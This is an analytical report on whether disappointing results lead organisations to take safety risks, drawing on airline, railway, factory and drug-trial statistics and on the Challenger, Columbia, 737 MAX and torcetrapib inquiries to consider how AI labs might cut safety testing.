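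The evidence that a new decision-maker reduces escalation is mixed. Kelly and Milkman recommend bringing one in, citing a study of banks in which executive turnover predicted that a bank would stop propping up its problem loans. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several earlier studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. But Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that responsibility mattered only because people who had chosen a project liked it more. Newcomers who also preferred the project reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. A replacement chosen for sharing the founder's enthusiasm for a model may therefore change little.

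Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) returned to the question in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan also tested the removal of responsibility in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989), but there was no escalation for this to reduce. The researchers suspected this was because their participants all worked for one organisation and were making a familiar kind of decision.

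The evidence for accountability is weaker. An influential 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Staw suggested that people escalate less when others will judge how they made a decision and not only how it turned out. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could and did not find the effect. They then tried again with stronger accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, another entry in the atlas, lists the replication as failed.

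Changing the type of goal may reduce cheating. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning goals, which ask people to find better methods instead of hitting a number, reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. A lab could ask its safety team to find five new ways in which a model misbehaves, so that nobody has a reason to hide a failure. The lab would still need a pass mark to decide whether to release the model.

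### From students to a lab's leadership

Most of the participants were students, but that is probably the least of the problems with these experiments. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek cite research in which managers and business students gave similar results, and their own participants with business experience behaved much like those without it.

The length of the task matters more. Staw's students got one piece of bad news and made one decision about it in a single sitting. Leaders of a training run get bad news for weeks, and in some experiments, escalation faded when the bad news kept coming. Leaders also remember earlier projects. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having stuck with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one too early. A lab's reaction to a disappointing run may therefore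 depend on whether it regrets shelving a good model or releasing a bad one.

Leaders also decide in groups. According to Kelly and Milkman, groups are less likely than individuals to escalate, since somebody may point out the mistake, but they go further when they do. A stubborn sceptic who keeps attending board meetings is therefore some protection.

Timing probably puts a lab in a worse position than a student. Kelly and Milkman report that people become more committed to a project as it nears completion, partly because finishing it becomes the goal in place of the original one. Safety evaluations tend to come late, when the lab is least willing to stop.

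These experiments establish that a missed target can by itself make some people report their results less honestly, but they don't provide a rate that applies to executives. None of them measured a decision to expose other people to danger. A student who overstated a word count might gain $2, and nobody got hurt. Lab leaders have far more to gain from a release, but they also risk a public scandal, and the experiments don't show which would matter more.

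### A comparable experiment on release decisions

An experiment closer to the situation a lab faces would have teams of engineers and product managers tune a simulated training run. Software would make a randomly chosen half of the runs fall short of forecast. Each team would then decide whether to release its model at once or pay for another safety test.

The choice needs a correct answer, which Staw's task lacked. Suppose a release earns the team $10, but one model in five has a hidden flaw, and releasing a flawed model takes $60 from a donation to charity. The extra test costs the team $2 and detects every flaw, and the team doesn't release a model found to be flawed. Releasing without the test earns the team $10 but costs the charity 0.2 × $60 = $12 on average, a net loss of $2. Testing first earns the team 0.8 × $10 − $2 = $6 on average and costs the charity nothing. Testing is therefore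 better overall, but a team that cares only about its own money will skip it.

Every team would know that it faced the same one-in-five risk. If teams with disappointing runs skipped the test more often, the disappointment would be the cause. The experimenters could also tell some teams that a rival had just launched, give others a run that somebody else had started, and have a third group agree on a stopping rule beforehand. To look for subtler misreporting, they could ask each team to grade a few ambiguous answers on an honesty test that its model was about to fail by one point.

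A second version would examine the inability argument by making the weaker models safer, so that only one in ten has a flaw. Releasing at once would then be worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = $4 on average, and testing first would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = $7, so testing would still be the better choice. With these payoffs, skipping the test makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 4%. Teams that skipped it at 10% would be treating a somewhat safer model as if it were safe.

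The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough teams. If 30% of successful teams and 50% of disappointed ones skipped the test, the experimenters would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40% and 50%, they would need about 385 in each group. The frontier labs don't have that many senior leaders, so most of the participants would have to come from elsewhere in the industry.

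## Statistics from airlines, railways, factories and drug makers

To test whether disappointing results make a business more dangerous, researchers need industries where businesses injure people and someone records the injuries. In the United States, airlines, railways and factories report accidents to the government, and drug makers publish results from their trials. But companies don't have bad years at random, so something else could have caused both the bad result and the harm.

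### Airlines and railways

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured performance by the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, and compared it with the next year's accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured somebody or badly damaged the aircraft. Her model was

expected accidents = departures × e^(β × margin + other factors)

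where the other factors include flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the calendar year. Her estimate of β was −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) could therefore expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of 1981 to 1986, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

This estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison rules out the simplest rival explanation, that some managers are good at both profit and safety. But a change within one airline, such as new management or an ageing fleet, could still hurt both.

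The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. For those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, the within-airline estimate implies about 32% more accidents when the margin is 10 points lower. Airlines with more than 225,000 flights showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to establish that the groups differed, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of serious harm. At small airlines, each extra point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents as their margins rose. Airlines report some of these incidents themselves, so the figures partly reflect their willingness to report. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily and that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely.

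*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) also found an inverse relationship, using more data from after the government deregulated the industry in 1978.

In 2013 Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, published a different answer. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, he compared the financial performance of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with a profitability goal. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its goal, and the likelihood fell by 7% for each 10% that performance deviated from the goal in either direction.

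Madsen studied 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, and found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents. He doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, and thinks that people take more risks near a target without realising it. The main problem with this explanation is that an airline whose profits have just changed a lot is probably changing in other ways too. If it is closing difficult routes or grounding its oldest planes, it could become safer for reasons unrelated to the target.

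In a 2019 study, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve examined what airlines worldwide did after an accident that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, airlines with above-average safety records increased their aircraft sales after such an accident by 55% if their profits were low and by 29% if their profits were high. Among airlines with worse records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits.

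Gaba and Greve conclude that managers respond most strongly to whichever goal matters more for survival. A weak airline may not survive another crash, so it becomes cautious, as the shifting-focus model predicts for a firm near its survival point. But a struggling airline also needs cash, especially after a crash frightens passengers away, so some of the aircraft sales may have had little to do with safety. The study also measures aircraft sales, not later accidents. Gaba and Greve suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft because they suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made the airline less safe. After an embarrassing failure, a lab could similarly take a visible precaution while trimming tests that nobody outside knows about.

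On the railways, the disappointing result was the accident rate. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Dahlin and Baum analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its aspiration level, it learned mainly from its own operations and accidents. When the rate was further away, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. This fits the idea that organisations make small local fixes after a narrow miss and search more broadly after a wide one. However, deregulation and mergers transformed American railroads in the same period, and either could have changed whom a railroad learned from.

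A lab that badly fails its own safety tests might therefore learn more from studying its rivals than from reviewing its own records. It can do this only if the rivals disclose their failures, as railroads are required to do with their accidents.

### Factories and other workplaces

Managers of public companies also have an outside target, the profit that stock analysts forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at firms that met or just beat the forecast with injuries at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The study used more than 35,000 records, each covering one workplace for one year, from 868 American firms between 2002 and 2011.

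Caskey and Ozel singled out firms that had met the earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Earlier research had found that such firms are more likely to have managed their earnings to get there. The median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 workers, against 3.69 in the other groups. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the increase at 5 to 15%. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives roughly 12%.

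The study found signs of two causes. Among firms that just met analysts' forecasts, injuries were higher where workers produced more, which suggests that they were hurrying or working longer hours. Injuries were also higher where the firm had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. This is only an indirect measure of safety spending, because companies don't publish their safety budgets. The main weakness of the evidence is that a rush of orders could both lift a firm to its forecast and overwork its staff, even if no manager was trying to meet the forecast.

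Firms that reached the target had more injuries than firms that just missed it, though both must have felt much the same pressure. Perhaps some firms missed because they refused to overwork people or cut training. A study of only the firms with disappointing results would leave out those that avoided disappointment by endangering their workers.

Later researchers have found similar patterns outside workplace safety. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2022 study in which American firms released 15% more toxic material when they met or just beat forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. It also cites a 2020 study of visits from headquarters, in which workplaces that managers could reach easily normally had fewer violations than others, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts. Closer attention from senior managers may therefore harm safety when they are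 worried about meeting a target.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) looked at shortages of money rather than missed targets. They matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 firms. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time, and the link between injuries and a firm's cash disappeared in that comparison.

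To better isolate the effect of cash on injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw used three outside events that raised or lowered some firms' cash. Each percentage below is the estimated change in injuries from a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell by 8.7% at firms that had such profits.
- In the 2007–08 financial crisis, firms with large debts falling due could not easily refinance them. Their injuries rose by 11.9%.
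- When oil prices rose, oil companies had more to spend at their other workplaces. Injuries there fell by 8.4%.

None of the three is a clean experiment. The firms that the crisis hit hardest already differed from the comparison group, and their injury rates had been following a different trend. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 firms. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry, the effect of the tax change was no longer significant in their main model, though it was in another. Still, the three events are unrelated, so it is unlikely that they all produced the same false result. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite an earlier study that found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but they discount it because its sample was small and it did not compare each firm with itself over time.

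Researchers explain that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and nobody can measure them well. They roughly estimate that each injury cost a firm $99,000, so firms short of cash were probably making cuts that would cost them money later. An AI lab that is short of chips could do the same, even if it has plenty of money.

### Drug trials

Developing a drug is more like a large training run than flying a plane is, because a company spends heavily on something that may not work and must decide after each stage whether to continue. A Phase I trial is small and mainly tests safety. Phase II tests whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III tests this again on a much larger scale. In one sample of drugs from large companies, the average cost was about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III.

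Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Large, "mature" companies were testing 139 of them. The other 96 belonged to "early stage" companies, which had revenue below $30 million and often just one drug in development. Guedj and Scharfstein suspected that managers with only one drug would be slow to give it up. In their model, such a manager goes on to Phase II if

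p·X − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance of success, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get by stopping and selling the compound. The extra term, b, is what the manager personally gains from keeping the project alive, such as a job or expertise that is useful only for this drug. It can also stand for overoptimism.

Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success is worth $200 million and the compound is worth nothing if the company stops. If b is zero, the trial is worth running when the chance of success is at least 12%. If running the trial is worth an extra $10 million to the manager whatever the result (b = $10 million), the manager goes ahead when the chance is at least 7%.

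| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Of those drugs, share that reached Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure is a single drug out of 31. Among the drugs that moved to Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 28.6% of those from mature companies and 8.5% of those from early-stage ones.

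An alternative explanation is that small companies had worse drugs, or riskier ones that would have earned more if they had worked. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose what to test for commercial as well as scientific reasons, so the drugs in trials are not comparable samples. Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for market size and the drug's novelty, and their results changed little. The early-stage companies' successful drugs also sold less than the mature companies' did, which counts against the idea that they chose riskier drugs for larger payoffs. The comparison by cash reserves is less exposed to this problem because all the companies in it were small. But a company may have had more cash because investors believed in its drug, and its managers may have believed in it for the same reasons.

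None of this measures harm to patients, and the study doesn't follow a company's reaction to a bad result. Tumour shrinkage in Phase I had no statistically clear effect on whether a drug advanced. What the evidence supports is that companies with nothing else to work on are slower to stop. For AI, that is a reason to worry more about a start-up with one large model than about a lab with several projects running. (Large companies also take failing drugs a long way, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib.)

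Cash helps in factories, where it pays for training and maintenance, but here it can do harm by letting managers continue a project they should have dropped. A well-funded lab might therefore keep its safety team intact and still spend too long trying to rescue a bad model.

In a 2020 paper, *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani checked p-values from the US trial registry for suspicious patterns. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if the drug does nothing, and by convention a value below 5% counts as a success. In Phase III trials by small companies, the number of results jumped just below 5%. Phase III trials also succeeded more often than Phase II trials. For large companies, this was almost entirely because they had dropped weak drugs between the two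 phases, but for small companies that explained only about half of the difference.

The jump resembles the behaviour of the students who overstated their word counts when they were one word short. It doesn't show that anybody invented data, because a company can get the same pattern by choosing a favourable method of analysis or by not reporting a trial that narrowly failed. The study can't show which companies did so or whether patients were harmed.

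Deadlines can also affect the people who check the results. US law sets target dates for the Food and Drug Administration to finish its drug reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about five times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could have been anywhere from slightly above one to nearly 30, and agency staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. Nobody in this study had missed a target, but safety testers at a lab with a fixed launch date are in much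 the same position as these reviewers.

### Narrow and wide misses

Madsen found the most danger close to the target, as did Caskey and Ozel. Rose found more danger as profits fell, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more as debt grew.

Part of the disagreement comes from the mathematics. Rose's formula can only rise or fall steadily with profit, so it would miss a peak in the middle. If Madsen is right, and an airline exactly on target has a risk of 100, then airlines 10% and 20% above the target have risks of about 93 and 86. A straight line through all three slopes down, as if profit made flying safer. Airlines 10% and 20% below the target have the same risks as those above it, so a line through them and the on-target airline slopes up, as if profit made flying more dangerous. This may be why earlier studies of airlines contradicted each other, as Madsen argues.

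A symmetrical peak can't fully explain Rose's result, however. She compared each airline with its own long-run average, so its good and bad years should have roughly balanced. A symmetrical peak would then have produced almost no slope, but she found a steeper one.

The two also define a bad year differently. Madsen compared an airline with its own recent past. If an airline's margin drops from 5% to −5% and stays there, its first bad year is far below its recent results, so Madsen's finding implies a lower risk. Five years later, its recent results are just as bad, so it is on target again and the finding implies that the risk is back at its peak. Rose's method counts all five years as bad. Both could be right if the danger comes from a long slump, as the airline puts off training and new aircraft.

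The studies also cover different periods. Caskey and Ozel counted injuries while managers were still trying to reach the forecast. Rose looked at the year after a poor margin, and Cohn and Wardlaw at the year after higher debt. Just before a deadline, a company can close a small gap by working people harder, but it can't close a large one that way and has less reason to try. After a large failure, it may be short of money for a long time. Both kinds of miss could therefore be dangerous, narrow ones before the deadline and wide ones after it.

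The first danger, that a lab skips tests, would arise if its model were almost good enough and its launch date were close, because dropping a week of tests might give the lab the time it needed. If the model were hopeless, the lab would call off the launch and have no reason to skip tests. The second danger would come later, if the lab moved chips and staff from safety research to another attempt. The evidence to look for is therefore a shorter test period before release if the model narrowly missed its target, and a smaller safety team some months later if it missed by a lot.

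This is a conjecture based on industries that measure different things, and none of these studies followed the same companies through both stages. The effects are also modest, with most estimates for accidents and injuries between about 5 and 15%. If labs behaved like these companies, a disappointing result would make an accident somewhat more likely but would rarely be the main cause.

### How AI labs differ

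Airlines have a regulator that sets minimum standards and inspects them, which limits how much a bad year can affect safety. Rose gives this as one explanation for finding no such effect at large airlines. Outside pressure also seems to help in factories. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at firms that relied on government contracts. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower where insurance was expensive. AI labs have newer and looser rules, and they usually decide for themselves whether a model has passed. A disappointing result could therefore affect safety more at a lab than at an airline, and Madsen considers airlines a conservative test even among dangerous industries.

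Accidents are also much harder to count in AI. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.35 accidents each per year, and even with 30 years of data she could not settle whether small and large airlines differed. Suppose that one model release in 20 led to a serious failure, and that a disappointing run raised this risk by 7%. A researcher would need about 63,000 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if a disappointing run doubled the risk, the study would need more than 400 in each group, which is far more large releases than the frontier labs have made. Studies of labs will have to measure something less rare than accidents, such as days of testing or the share of compute that goes to safety research. Like Gaba and Greve's aircraft sales, and unlike Rose's accidents, these measure practice rather than harm.

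An airline also repeats nearly the same operation thousands of times a week, so if it cuts maintenance, small failures soon appear and can serve as a warning. A lab releases a large model a few times a year, and each one differs from the last, so a clean record is weaker evidence about the next release. Once a model is released, though, people use it millions of times. An airline that skips an inspection endangers the passengers on one aircraft, whereas a flaw that a lab misses by skipping a test is in every copy of the model. The lab can, however, correct or withdraw all the copies it still controls at the same time.

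## Inquiries into Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX, and a drug trial that was stopped

Accident inquiries can show who ignored which warning, because investigators read the memos and question the people who wrote them. Statistics can link accidents to tight budgets or narrow targets, but they rarely provide that detail. Before the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX disasters, organisations that had fallen behind their own promises or a rival went ahead despite warnings. Pfizer, by contrast, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug but dropped it on the day it learned that more patients were dying with the drug than without it.

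### Challenger's schedule and seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. By then, NASA was flying far less often than it had planned. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), an early plan called for a flight every week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985, which strained its staff and equipment, and had scheduled 15 for 1986.

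Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The review that certified Challenger as ready took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, engineers finished inspecting that shuttle's booster rockets and found new damage to the seals, too late for the reviewers to consider it.

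Each booster consisted of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to hold in the hot gas. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, had not expected gas to touch the rings. But the Presidential Commission traced warnings back to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol disagreed, and the design stayed. Gas burned into a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived that requirement about a week before the next launch.

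The damage then became more common. In the commission's table, the joints between segments had damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next 15. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. This 0.005-inch margin became a reason to keep flying. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, at a higher pressure from 1984. This seems to have blown holes in the putty that protected the rings, so the safety check was probably adding to the damage.

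### The burden of proof

January 28 was forecast to be much colder than any earlier launch day. In a teleconference the night before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been at any earlier launch. They pointed out that a lot of soot had got past the rings on that flight. Someone replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not put a number on the danger when NASA asked.

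Comparing only those two damaged flights provides little evidence, but including the undamaged flights makes the pattern clearer. In the 15 flights after NASA raised the test pressure, the joints between segments were damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature below 65°F, and on only two of the 11 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones. The 65°F cutoff was chosen in hindsight, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

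George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. One of its executives told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the company recommended a launch.

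Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund told the Presidential Commission that the burden of proof had switched that evening: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." This reversal matters most when the evidence is thin. If the data suggest a 10% chance of failure, nobody can prove either that the launch is safe or that it will fail, so it goes ahead only if the rule requires proof of failure.

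Hardy had also said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the flight. But the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate NASA, a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy said the discussion was much like those before other flights. The launch director and three more senior officials never heard about the objection. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch.

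### Normalisation of deviance

One reading of these events is that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to protect the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission thought that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept something their own standards once ruled out. A ring burns, the shuttle lands safely, and engineers treat the burn as evidence of what the rings can survive. They then compare the next burn with the last one instead of with the original design, in which rings did not burn. In this account, nobody has to decide to risk the crew. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists production pressure among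 the causes Vaughan identified, along with deference to hierarchy and the habit of following rules.

The commission's findings partly support her account. Neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers seem to have thought the damage critical, and those at Marshall believed they had ample margin. But Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know it existed. The two explanations can overlap, since a manager with a schedule to keep has a reason to believe the more reassuring interpretation of the data.

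The threat of punishment might deter someone who knowingly takes a risk, but it does little to deter someone who thinks the risk is small. A limit fixed in advance and enforced by an outsider could restrain both. An AI lab could gradually accept more risk in the same way if it released a model that had slightly failed a safety test, saw no harm, and used that score as the standard for the next model.

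### Columbia and a fixed date

On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA's design rules forbade the tank to shed debris, yet debris had struck the shuttle on every flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted seven foam losses from the same part of the tank, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with pictures good enough to check. The first six did no serious harm, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. The board called this normalisation of deviance, but Vaughan wrote much of one chapter of its report, so the board's conclusion is not independent support for her theory.

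NASA was also trying to recover from a disappointment. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the agency had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. It planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001, but delays used up the slack, and by late summer 2002 NASA needed to launch 10 flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December the managers themselves estimated that Node 2 would launch one or two months late, but they kept the target.

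In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. The team that studied launch pictures recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss of this kind that it had noticed in this way. This time managers ordered a study instead, due on December 5, although the next launch was planned for November 10. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. A long delay to the November launch would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The headquarters safety office put the chance of another such loss at 1%, but the board's count implies about 10%.

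After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers declined to request them. The engineers estimated the damage with a model tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, reviewed the reasons for continuing to fly after the October strike and wrote to a colleague, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting where those reasons were accepted. The board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch, not the danger to Columbia.

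The board wrote only that the fixed date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two strikes, although this sequence makes the date look decisive. Managers had been relaxed about foam for years before anyone chose the date. In 1988, months after shuttle flights resumed following Challenger, NASA had a crew use a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm to inspect damage from a debris strike. Columbia did not carry an arm, but managers also turned down the other ways to inspect the damage. They had therefore probably lost some of their caution gradually, and the deadline made this worse.

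*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all reported a lot of it. The board sided with the workers. If labs are similar, a chief executive's denial that a deadline affected testing is weak evidence that it didn't, even if the denial is sincere.

### Who could stop a launch

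The Challenger commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors objected to this in 1990, and reviewers in 1999 and 2002 also found that the safety staff were not independent enough.

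NASA's managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation over a safety concern. But the board found that safety staff had been largely silent about the foam and had often accepted serious risks without analysis. Cost-cutting had made their position worse, as the shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade and NASA had handed much of its safety work to a contractor.

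The 2002 reviewers had proposed requiring three "keys" for a launch, held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop a launch or step in during a flight. An AI lab has NASA's old arrangement if its safety team gets its budget and computing time from the executive responsible for the release.

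### Boeing and a rival's aircraft

Boeing's trouble began when it fell behind a rival. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering an entirely new aircraft when American Airlines, an important customer, turned to Airbus for a large order in July 2011. The next month Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design that Boeing could deliver much sooner than a new aircraft.

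The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the September 2020 report of an investigation by Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee, concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Pilot training was part of that competition, because airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it.

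This gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. Minutes from 2013 show that employees worried that describing it as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this result, even though some of the employees who knew about it were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf.

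Boeing replied that it had made mistakes and learned hard lessons, that it had cooperated fully with the committee, and that the redesigned MAX had undergone intensive review. It had also maintained that the original design met the FAA's requirements. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. The evidence that Boeing withheld information is therefore stronger than the evidence that its leaders, under pressure from Airbus, told anyone to do so.

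The FAA was independent and could ground the aircraft, but this was not enough to prevent a second crash. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### Pfizer and torcetrapib

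Pfizer designed the heart drug torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and in a trial with about 15,000 patients it did so by about 72%. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on the drug, according to press reports, and needed a successor to its best-selling drug, Lipitor. On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important drugs of its generation.

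Two days later Pfizer ended the trial. Half the patients were taking torcetrapib with Lipitor's active ingredient, and the other half were taking that ingredient alone. In the first group 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in the second. If torcetrapib made no difference to deaths, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur a little under 1% of the time. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports final counts of 93 and 59 deaths.

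Pfizer had decided in advance how the trial could end early. An independent board of experts checked the deaths as the trial went on and could see which group was doing worse, while Pfizer's managers could not. The board had no legal power to end the trial and could only recommend stopping, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to keep giving patients the drug after such a warning.

Thiokol's engineers had only a few damaged seals as evidence, and they had to persuade NASA, their company's customer. The board monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib had no stake in the drug and could check the deaths against a comparison group. The comparison group probably mattered as much as the board's independence, because 82 deaths among about 7,500 patients with a high risk of heart disease would not have looked alarming alone. Pfizer also had less to gain from continuing than NASA or Boeing did,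 because it could not sell torcetrapib without showing regulators the deaths.

Even with this arrangement, the board acted only after 31 more people had died in the group taking torcetrapib than in the other group. Pfizer had gone ahead with the large trial even though earlier trials had shown that the drug raised blood pressure.

### The limits of an inquiry

These inquiries are good at finding out who knew what, in what order, and who could have stopped the project. The Challenger commission asked four senior officials whether they had known about Thiokol's objection, and all four said no. Without such questions, outsiders might reasonably have assumed that NASA's leaders had considered the engineers' advice and rejected it.

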